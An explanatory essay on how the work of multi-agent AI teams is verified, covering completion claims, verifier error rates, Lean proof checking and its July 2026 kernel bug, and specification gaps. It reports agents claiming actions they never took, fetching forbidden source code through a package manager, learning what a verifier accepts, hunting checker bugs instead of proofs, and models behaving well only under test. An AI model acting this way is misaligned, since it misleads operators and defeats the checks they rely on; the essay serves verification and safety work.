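# Verifying the work of multi-agent AI systems when success has no formal test

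## What it means for a team of agents to finish a task

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each running on a language model, that work together on one task. In 2026 such groups write software, compile research reports and search for mathematical proofs, often for hours without a person stepping in. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, put up to 1,024 agents on a single programming job. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had worked on one mathematical problem. Nobody can follow that much activity as it happens, so someone has to judge afterwards whether the work is good and whether the agents went about it in an acceptable way. Making that judgement is called verification. A program can settle whether the result is right for a few kinds of work, above all formal proofs, but for most kinds it can settle only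 part of the question.

### Agents, teams and runs

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a terminal for running commands, a web browser or a message channel. The software around it is the *harness*, which carries out each command the model writes and returns the result. The same model can do better or worse in a different harness. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, names each agent after its model but warns that it measures the harness as well as the model.

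A *team* is several agents working on one task. In many products, a lead agent hands out the pieces. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the lead starts a subagent with a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back. Agensh has no lead. Each of its agents repeats five steps: it reads the goal and the others' progress, announces which piece of work it will take, does the work, checks the result against the criteria for that piece, and merges it into a shared workspace. The agent that did the work also checks it, although other agents often reviewed the result before the merge.

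A *run* starts when an operator (the person or organisation that wants the work) gives the harness a task description, a set of starting files and usually a time limit. The harness stores the messages, tool calls and results in a *run record*.

Runs most often end because the agent decides to stop. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, asked nine models to rebuild 200 existing programs, each from a working copy of the program and its manual but without its source code. In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent chose to submit its work before reaching any limit. No submission passed all the hidden tests for its program. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that the reason on some of the harder ProgramBench tasks was that a single agent stops as soon as its own checks pass. On one of these tasks, a database tool, an agent running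 GPT-5.6 Sol declared itself finished with 47% of the hidden tests passing. Adding one sentence to its instructions, telling it to try out the original program thoroughly first, raised that to 75%, and the later GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without the sentence. Better models therefore stop less prematurely, though a program that passes 88% of the tests is still unfinished.

Other runs end when time runs out. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes rebuilding a program as a task with no natural stopping point, because the share of tests passed keeps rising as long as the agents keep working. Zhan and colleagues gave teams of different sizes six hours to rebuild pandoc, a widely used document converter. The single agent ended with 33.89% of the tests passing, and the team of 1,024 with 55.06%. Some harnesses never stop on their own. In *Building a C compiler with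 a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes 16 agents in an endless loop, with instructions to keep going until the result was perfect.

So the end of a run is weak evidence that the task is done, and the rest of the evidence has to come from a *verifier*. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a claim that a task is done, such as a program that runs tests, a second language model that grades the work, or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the three. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers that look unusual. Models can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and need to be calibrated against people's. People are the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. It also matters who does the checking. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems,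 Part 6*, distinguishes an agent that checks its own work from a separate checker, and both from a gate that blocks further work until the check passes. He cites data on seven multi-agent frameworks in which 23.5% of all observed failures were failures of verification, meaning that the team stopped too early or that its checks were incomplete or wrong.

### Three claims in "the task is done"

When an agent reports at the end of a run that the task is done, it can be making three separate claims: that the output is right, that the run followed its rules, and that the team worked together as intended.

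The claim about the output concerns the final product, and a verifier can often test it without knowing how the agents made the product. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by telling a customer "Your flight has been booked". The verifier needs to check whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The claim about the rules concerns everything the agents did along the way. A verifier cannot test it from the product alone, because the reservation would look the same if an agent had cancelled another passenger's seat to make room.

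Measurements on single agents show how often an agent reaches the right end state while breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated airline and shop customers and are scored on reaching the right end state. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes contained a violation, such as inventing a company policy or claiming an action the agent had never taken. They call these corrupt successes. The range is rough, since GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models tested. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents a tool for finding broken procedures in run records, reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score broke at least one. Those runs came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model. The count of violations also doesn't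 measure harm, since the one the paper counts most often is minor. In those cases, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade.

The claim about cooperation concerns how the agents split the work, what they told each other and who checked whom. A team can follow every rule and still cooperate badly. When Carlini's 16 agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so for a while they achieved no more than one agent would have. Good cooperation doesn't guarantee that the team did its task either, since agents may work together toward a goal the operator never set, as in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams during an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

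### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A *false acceptance* occurs when the verifier accepts work that does not meet the task, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects work that does. Carlini's compiler shows how easily a false acceptance could happen. He had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, but on one family of processors the result could start Linux only by calling GCC, an existing compiler, for an early stage of the process. Carlini reports this openly, but the compiler would have passed a test that checked only whether Linux starts.

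For false rejection there is a case in Anthropic's article. Its model Opus 4.5 had to book a flight in a successor of τ-bench and found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. The benchmark marked it as a failure. (An airline might side with the benchmark, which is a reminder that somebody has to say what success is before either error has a meaning.)

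The false acceptance rate is the share of *bad* work that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate the share of *good* work that it rejects. Neither gives the figure an operator most wants, the share of accepted work that is bad. Take 200 submissions, of which 50 are good, and a verifier with both rates at 10%. It accepts 45 good submissions and 15 bad ones, so a quarter of what it accepts is bad. If only 10 of the 200 are good, the same verifier accepts 9 good and 19 bad, and now two thirds of the accepted work is bad. With *g* for the share of good work, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate, the share is

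a(1 − g) / [a(1 − g) + (1 − r)g].

The harder the task, the smaller *g*, and the less an acceptance is worth.

The risk of accepting bad work grows when a team may resubmit until something passes. If the verifier accepts 10% of bad attempts and the team's first 20 attempts are all bad, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so their attempts are not quite independent, which lowers this probability. But agents can raise it by learning from each rejection what the verifier looks for.

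### Why some work is cheap to check

Many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, as Wei illustrates with sudoku in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed grid only requires reading each row, column and box once. The Clay Mathematics Institute gives a numerical example. Few people could say whether 13,717,421 is the product of two smaller numbers, but anyone told that it equals 3607 × 3803 can confirm it with a calculator.

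A formal proof has the same property. A program can check whether each line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, and the check does not depend on how the proof was found or whether one person or a thousand agents wrote it.

In all these cases, the answer comes with evidence that takes far less work to check than to find. Computer scientists call the class of yes-or-no problems with this feature NP. When the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is some piece of evidence that a computer can check in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The P versus NP question, which Stephen Cook formulated in 1971, is whether every such problem can also be solved quickly. Nobody has proved that any of these problems takes long to solve, but in practice checking a solution, such as a completed sudoku, takes much less work than finding it.

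Many tasks take as much work to check as to do. If someone adds up a thousand figures, the only way to check the total is to add them up again. If a report claims to cover every relevant study, a checker who doubts it has to search for studies. One missing study refutes a claim about every study, but no single fact confirms it. Similarly, in software, it is easy to check that a particular line leaks passwords once somebody has pointed it out, but checking that nothing in the program leaks them can take longer than writing the program did.

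Research tasks are also hard to judge because the standard for finishing them varies. Anthropic notes that a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards, and that experts may disagree on whether a survey is comprehensive. More careful checking does not settle that disagreement.

An operator can sometimes make work easier to check by asking the team for more than the result itself. The thousand figures could come with a subtotal for every page, so that two people can check different pages at once and find an error quickly. A program could come with a proof that it does what it should. The team then has more to do, and a strict operator will send back some good work only because its evidence is incomplete.

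### The document converter

Suppose a hundred agents have to write a replacement for a document converter, a program that turns, say, a word-processor file into a web page. They can run the original but cannot read its source code. The operator requires the replacement to convert files as the original does and to have documentation a newcomer can follow. The agents may not copy the original, and they may use the network only to install ready-made software packages from public collections. Because they work as a team, an agent other than the author must review every change before it is merged.

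Some of these conditions contain a part that a program can check and a part that it cannot, so it helps to split them.

| Requirement | How far a program can check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The code builds and starts on a clean machine | Fully | Nothing, for that type of machine |
| The commands printed in the documentation run | Fully | Whether they are the commands a newcomer needs |
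| A second agent approved every change | Fully, from the history of the shared files | Whether the reviewer looked properly |
| It converts files as the original does | Partly, by comparing outputs on sample files | Every file that nobody tried |
| The network served only to install packages | Partly, from a log of addresses | What was in the packages, and what the agents did with it |
| Nobody copied the original | Partly, by searching for identical files and passages | A translation into another programming language; code the model remembers from training |
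| A newcomer can follow the documentation | Not at all | A newcomer has to try |
| Reviewers took their task seriously | Not at all | Somebody has to judge the reviews |

ProgramBench shows that the rules in the two rows on the network and on copying can be hard to apply. Yang and colleagues at first allowed internet access but told the agents not to look up source code. A panel of nine model judges then flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for three of the four models they tried, and 1% for the fourth. Some agents had fetched the original program through a package manager, the same tool that installs permitted packages, and such a download looks like any other installation in a log of addresses. In another run, an agent read the source code of libraries that were already on its machine and that the original program also used. Five judges called that a violation and four did not. A better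 log would not have resolved the split, because the judges disagreed about what the rule meant. The benchmark now blocks internet access entirely, which an operator cannot do if its agents need to install packages.

A task has no formal test, or *no machine-checkable criterion*, when nobody knows a program that accepts every successful outcome and rejects every other. The outcome includes what happened during the run as well as the product, since the operator in the converter example made following the rules part of success. The definition requires only that nobody knows such a program, because one may exist undiscovered. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, for example, there is some enormous lookup table with the right verdict for each one, but nobody could fill it in.

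The definition leaves room for partial checks, which err in different directions. A converter that fails a set of fair tests is certainly wrong, as Yang and colleagues say of their own tests, but one that passes may still differ from the original on an input that nobody tried. A formal proof that the two programs agree on every input would justify accepting the converter, but a team that fails to produce a proof may still have written a faultless converter.

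The operator wants every row of the table satisfied, so if no program can check one of them, the task as a whole has no machine-checkable criterion. Checking the other rows first still saves labour, because no newcomer needs to try the manual if the code does not build or half the sample files come out wrong.

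## What a proof checker guarantees about a team's output

Formal proofs come closest, of all the work that teams of agents produce, to having a success criterion that a machine can check. The large AI-written proofs of 2026 are in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which combines a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs with software that checks them. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), now develops it. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked. A comparatively small program within Lean, called the *kernel*, checks whether a proof is valid.

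### From a statement to a verdict

Here is a short theorem in Lean with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It takes two propositions, p and q, and a hypothesis h that both are true. The conclusion, "q and p", comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, one of p and one of q. So `h.1` is a proof of p, `h.2` is a proof of q, and the angle brackets pair them in the new order.

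The kernel works out what each piece proves. It finds that the pair in the second line proves "q and p", which matches the conclusion in the first line, so it accepts the theorem. If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the kernel would have found a proof of p where it needed a proof of q and rejected the theorem. Programmers call this kind of comparison type checking, because it resembles how a compiler refuses to add a number to a date. Checking a million-line proof involves many comparisons of the same kind.

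Nobody writes long proofs in such an explicit form. Authors, human or AI, write commands such as `simp` (short for "simplify"), and a part of Lean called the elaborator runs the commands and assembles the full proof. The elaborator is allowed to be wrong. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that an author who wants to cheat can bypass it anyway, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs without its help. (Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect.)

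The kernel receives only the statement, the finished proof, and the definitions and earlier theorems they use. It has no information about who wrote the proof or why, so a team's size and intentions cannot affect the verdict. This is useful because members of a team make mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents proved the theorem in August 2026. On the last evening, an agent found that it had approved a false lemma (an auxiliary theorem) because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side. It looked again only because another agent had objected. Even without that objection, the lemma could not have ended up in the finished proof, because a false statement has no proof for the kernel to accept.

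A large team adds a risk of circular proofs. The Claude agents' platform, Prove2Me, checked each theorem separately, using only the statements of the theorems it relied on, not their proofs. Two theorems that relied on each other could both have passed without either having a real proof. So when the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents told the project's readers that this was still "pending the independent re-check", which would include a search for circular proofs.

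### The checks around the kernel

A Lean file can build without an error and still fail to establish the theorem in its title. Several further checks close the gaps.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| No `sorry` anywhere | The author put a placeholder where a proof should be, and everything built on it passes too |
| Only the standard axioms | The author assumed the hard part instead of proving it |
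| Replay of the finished proof through the kernel | Code in the proof files kept part of the proof away from the kernel during the build |
| Comparison with a trusted statement | The file proves something easier under the same name |
| A second, independent kernel | The first kernel contains a programming mistake |
| A person reads the statement and its definitions | The words in the statement do not have their usual meaning |

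An axiom is something Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three. One allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, another makes equivalent propositions equal, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem, including any leftover `sorry`. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns of a less obvious shortcut, `native_decide`, which hands part of the verification to Lean's compiler. The compiler is much larger than the kernel, so more can go wrong.

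The Lean FRO's comparator tool checks a submitted theorem against a reference file. Someone other than the proof's author writes this file, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem. The tool then confirms that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly and that its proof uses no further axioms.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested which checks catch misleading Lean proofs, using seven toy files that all build successfully and that anyone can rerun. One is honest, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to show that 1 is prime. Inspecting the axioms exposed two of the six bad files, and replaying the proofs exposed another. The other three passed every kernel, including an independent one, because the tampering was in their definitions or types. Their theorems are true but don't mean what they seem to mean, and only someone who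 reads the definitions would notice.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

All of these checks assume that the kernel is correct, and in the summer of 2026 it was not. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

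The proof was nonetheless invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that is never true. Every statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept a proof of any statement. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after his report and released it the same day.

The mistake was in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean lets authors define new kinds of objects, such as lists and trees. When such a definition contains itself inside another kind of object, as when a tree's branches form a list of trees, the kernel generates an auxiliary definition. This auxiliary version left out any parameter that the original definition never used, so the kernel failed to check that parameter. An author could hide an ill-formed expression there and derive `False` from it. Lean's ordinary front end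 would have caught the expression, so the author had to send the definition straight to the kernel through metaprogramming (Lean code that produces other Lean code).

Nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. De Moura writes that the old nanoda happened to accept the hidden expression. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 states that the Lean bug could be exploited even in proofs checked with Comparator.

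The usual argument for running several kernels is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Lawrence Paulson, who created another proof assistant, Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. He compared independent checking to towing a spare car that also fails to start. De Moura's account, two days later, partly answers him. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the ones he found. Selsam was deliberately hunting for bugs, so his results do not refute Paulson about proofs that people had actually submitted, but they do show that the second kernel catches errors the first one misses.

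I think this weakens the guarantee very little for a proof written in the ordinary way, because nobody sends malformed definitions directly to the kernel by accident.

The danger is greater when a team searches for anything the checker will accept, because finding a bug may be easier than finding a proof. AI systems are good at finding such bugs. Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding another kernel bug, which did not get past comparator. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used GPT-5.6 to find a fault outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text. The fault let a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem appear with Lean's blue check marks. Two kernels give less protection against such a search than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because someone who knows a bug in each can build one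 proof that uses both. Each extra kernel still makes cheating harder. Users can also recheck a stored proof with a corrected kernel, so a false acceptance need not last.

Lean's developers responded by adding kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command that rechecks a proof inside a sandbox, optionally with four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as set theory contains none. Claude wrote both the kernel and that proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche malfunction, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust. The translation, con-ron, has its own proof that it follows the same checking algorithm.

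### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so nobody doubted the theorem when Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had formalized it. But the agents' 13 million lines of Lean still had to be checked to see whether they proved it. Dozens of agents had worked on the code for 11 days, and the final theorem depends on 29,511 others. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

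Anthropic's team began the recheck the next morning by recompiling all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later, it built them as a single project, with the build set to fail if the project contained a `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. The same build derives Mathlib's statement of the theorem from the agents' version. The team then checked the proof with comparator, which also replayed all of it through the kernel, and with a version of nanoda that had small, published changes to make it faster. Both accepted the proof.

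An outsider, Kevin Buzzard, also compiled the proof. Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem. He recounts in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores. A clean build on hardware of that size takes almost six hours.

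In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. According to a report on the Russian technology site ixbt, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, the agents took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one seventh as long as the first. Anthropic gave them a head start by supplying the definitions, a sketch of the classical argument, 60 statements to prove (including the final theorem) and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. A result counted only after Lean's built-in check accepted it. The report mentions neither a comparator nor a second kernel, so there is less published evidence for this proof than for the first.

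### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, by contrast, had no accepted proof. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, except a well-understood set, lie on one line. Much of what mathematicians would like to know about prime numbers depends on it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of as a paper.

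A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO. The statement was easier to check because Mathlib already contained one. Loeffler and Stoll had reported it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's proof. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the proof.

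Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he compiled all 175,187 files and found only the three standard axioms. The kernel Nanoda accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche, another kernel, in a little over three. Both took much less time than a build because they checked the finished proof without running the commands that produce it. A third kernel, lean4lean, stopped on five files when it reached a limit on computing steps. It accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit, so the first result would have been a false rejection if he had not tried again.

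The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the full proof by 21 November, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), another ixbt report, describes that check as still running in Sutherland's log a day later. Someone else may have finished it first. The discrepancy matters little because several other kernels accepted the proof.

The certificate covers only the statements that the tools compared. Alpöge's library also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the proof does not settle similar conjectures about wider families.

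### When nobody has vetted the statement

The Fermat and Riemann proofs had the advantage of short, famous statements whose terms Mathlib already defined. Even statements like these are easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but lets a, b and c be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition because it is well formed. This error would be discovered because no proof of the statement would pass. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is worse, because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

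Other statements need far more definitions. Axiom, a startup that builds AI for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to check to confirm that the Lean statement is correct, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, since most mistakes in such an intricate list would make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove, but a proof would not expose a mistake that made the theorem weaker.

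The problem grows when a team translates a whole library. In November 2026, Axiom announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that about 7,654 pages became some 16 million lines of Lean. A library has no single final theorem for a comparator to match, and every definition matters because others will build on it. The kernel can confirm that each proof fits its Lean statement, but people who know the subject have to judge whether thousands of statements mean the same as the originals. Mehta's article mentions no outside review.

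A paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem, as OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows. The release contained 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Buzzard says around 45% of them came with Lean code, though he also gives the number as 290, which would be 40%. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. So at most 252 papers, about a third of the release, could have a Lean proof of their main theorem. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet systematically run the remaining checks on many of them, although he has no reason to expect failures. Three of the papers without Lean code have been withdrawn because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a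 kernel catches.

A formal proof of the right theorem does not guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof it was meant to verify. An AI translator succeeds when Lean accepts its output, and it can achieve this by changing the argument. If the Lean statement is faithful, the theorem is still true, but no program has checked the written proof, which may contain an error. The paper also argues that no algorithm can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text, though a mathematician can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

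The same gap appears on a small scale. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website whose operators used Buzzard's questions to check 26 Lean files of their own. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Understanding and conduct

A proof can be valid without helping its readers understand the theorem. When mathematicians examined Wiles's first attempt at Fermat's theorem in 1993, they found a serious gap, and while repairing it he found a better argument. A kernel would also have found the gap, but it would not have helped anyone see why the theorem is true. Anthropic published the September proof without comments, and according to its documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. Roughly two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat one from another file word for word. The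 names can also mislead, since what the library calls Ribet's theorem is a restricted version that is sufficient for Fermat but not for someone who needs the general result.

Alpöge admits the same weakness. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he also said he had released the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since published a draft explanation. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

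The verdict also doesn't cover how the agents behaved. The Fermat team adapted 106 files from earlier human projects and credited them. The kernel would have accepted the same files if the agents had taken them from a private repository they had no permission to open. Compiling the proof files can also be dangerous, because compiling Lean code means running it. Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof inside a sandbox in case it contained code that would delete his files. The kernels that checked the Riemann proof worked on an export that contained only the finished proof and no code to run. This protected the verdict from tampering but could not show what else the code, or the agents that wrote it, had done.

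## Turning a task into specifications and tests

An operator who wants a program to check the document converter first has to turn the goal "convert files as the original does" into something a program can evaluate. Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, this goal has no one-line statement with an agreed meaning. The operator usually uses a formal specification, a test suite, or a check of the files and databases that the run leaves behind.

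### From an intention to a check

A *formal specification* states exactly what must be true for every input. For the converter, the obvious specification is that the new program gives the same output as the old one on every file. But proving this would require a mathematical description of the old program, and the agents cannot read its source code.

The operator could specify properties of the output instead. "Every output is a valid web page" is easy to make exact, but a converter that returns the same blank page for every file satisfies it. The operator could add that every word of the input must appear in the output in the same order. This rules out the blank page, but a converter could still turn every heading and table into plain text. And if the original converter moves footnotes to the bottom of the page, a faithful copy of it would fail the new requirement.

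An operator can build a *test suite* without a theory of documents by running the original converter on a few thousand sample files, storing the outputs and comparing the new converter's outputs with them. The hard part is deciding which differences matter. A byte-for-byte comparison rejects a page whose invisible formatting codes come in a different order, even though no reader could see the difference. A comparison that ignores spaces and line breaks accepts a converter that ruins program listings, where spaces carry meaning. Either way, the suite tests the new converter only on the sample files.

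A *state check* inspects what exists when the run is over. A script can confirm that every sample file has an output, that no agent has altered the samples, and that every installed package comes from a permitted collection. But if an agent downloaded the original, copied from it and deleted the download, the disk may show no trace of this.

### The specification gap

A claim about every input requires a formal specification, and proving such a claim used to take experts years. In 2026, several companies set out to have AI write these proofs in Lean, including the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI (Metz, New York Times). They hope to verify an application in hours or days. Logical Intelligence envisions formal proofs for all generated code.

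As Metz points out, someone must first write down how the application should behave. The proof then shows that the software meets this specification, but not that the specification describes what people wanted. The difference between the specification and what people wanted is the *specification gap*.

SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, so that others need not repeat the computation. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify 62 of its machine instructions, which are basic operations such as adding two numbers. The proofs were meant to show that each instruction matched the official description of RISC-V, the processor design that SP1 imitates. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs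 for 51 of the 62.

| What the Lean files contained | Instructions |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the right statement | 51 |
| An unfinished proof | 6 |
| No theorem | 3 |
| A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other | 1 |
| A theorem that leaves out some valid inputs | 1 |

Because of a copy-and-paste error, the contradictory theorem assumed that a value was both 0 and 1. That never happens, so the theorem covered no cases and Lean's kernel correctly accepted it. Four of the six unfinished proofs were about instructions that load two or four bytes from memory, but their specifications described loading one, so finishing them would have verified the wrong behaviour. Alex Hicks found both kinds of error with an AI agent that listed each theorem's goal and assumptions and judged whether they were reasonable for RISC-V.

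The last row of the table hid a real bug. One jump instruction has to set the final bit of its target address to zero, and SP1 skipped this step. The Lean theorem assumed that the address was a multiple of four before the step, which excluded every case where skipping it matters. SP1 passed 62 of 64 ordinary conformance tests. One failure exposed the bug, and the other involved an instruction that SP1 had never supported.

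In the excluded cases, SP1 crashed instead of producing a wrong result. All the theorems had the form "if SP1's checks accept this step, the step is correct", which would be true even of a machine whose checks accept nothing. So even a theorem without the extra assumption would not have ruled out these crashes.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, has several such gaps, some of which its developers list. It lets a customer check which language model wrote a reply. The provider publishes a mathematical fingerprint of the model and attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply. Operators could use this to confirm that a team's agents run on the model they chose.

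According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The developers do not promise that all three agree, so someone has to check the Lean statements by hand. The security theorem covers a slow verifier written in Lean, but customers would normally use a fast one written in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that they match, but it comes from tests rather than a proof. The program that generates the proofs has no formal tooling. A bug there could leave a genuine reply without a proof or leak information about the model, but a correct verifier would still reject a false claim.

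A specification must also define what counts as "the model". FlashProve's developers tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that calculates with whole numbers, while most services use floating-point numbers, which round differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's preferred word fragment at every position. An exact specification would therefore reject replies from an honest provider that runs the ordinary version. FlashProve also offers a looser rule that tolerates deviations but gives less assurance about which model replied.

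### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend formal guarantees far beyond software. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system that might cause a catastrophe. Testers can miss faults. They evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

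Tests assume, too, that the future will resemble the test conditions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but this may change if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. (The inference is weak even if they don't. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure.)

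The proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the result to progress in bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

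The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where exact modelling is too hard, it can overapproximate, which means assuming that more could happen than really can. For example, to prove that agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) cannot reach an outside address, we can assume that they may send any message and prove that the firewall blocks them all. This proof doesn't require a theory of language models.

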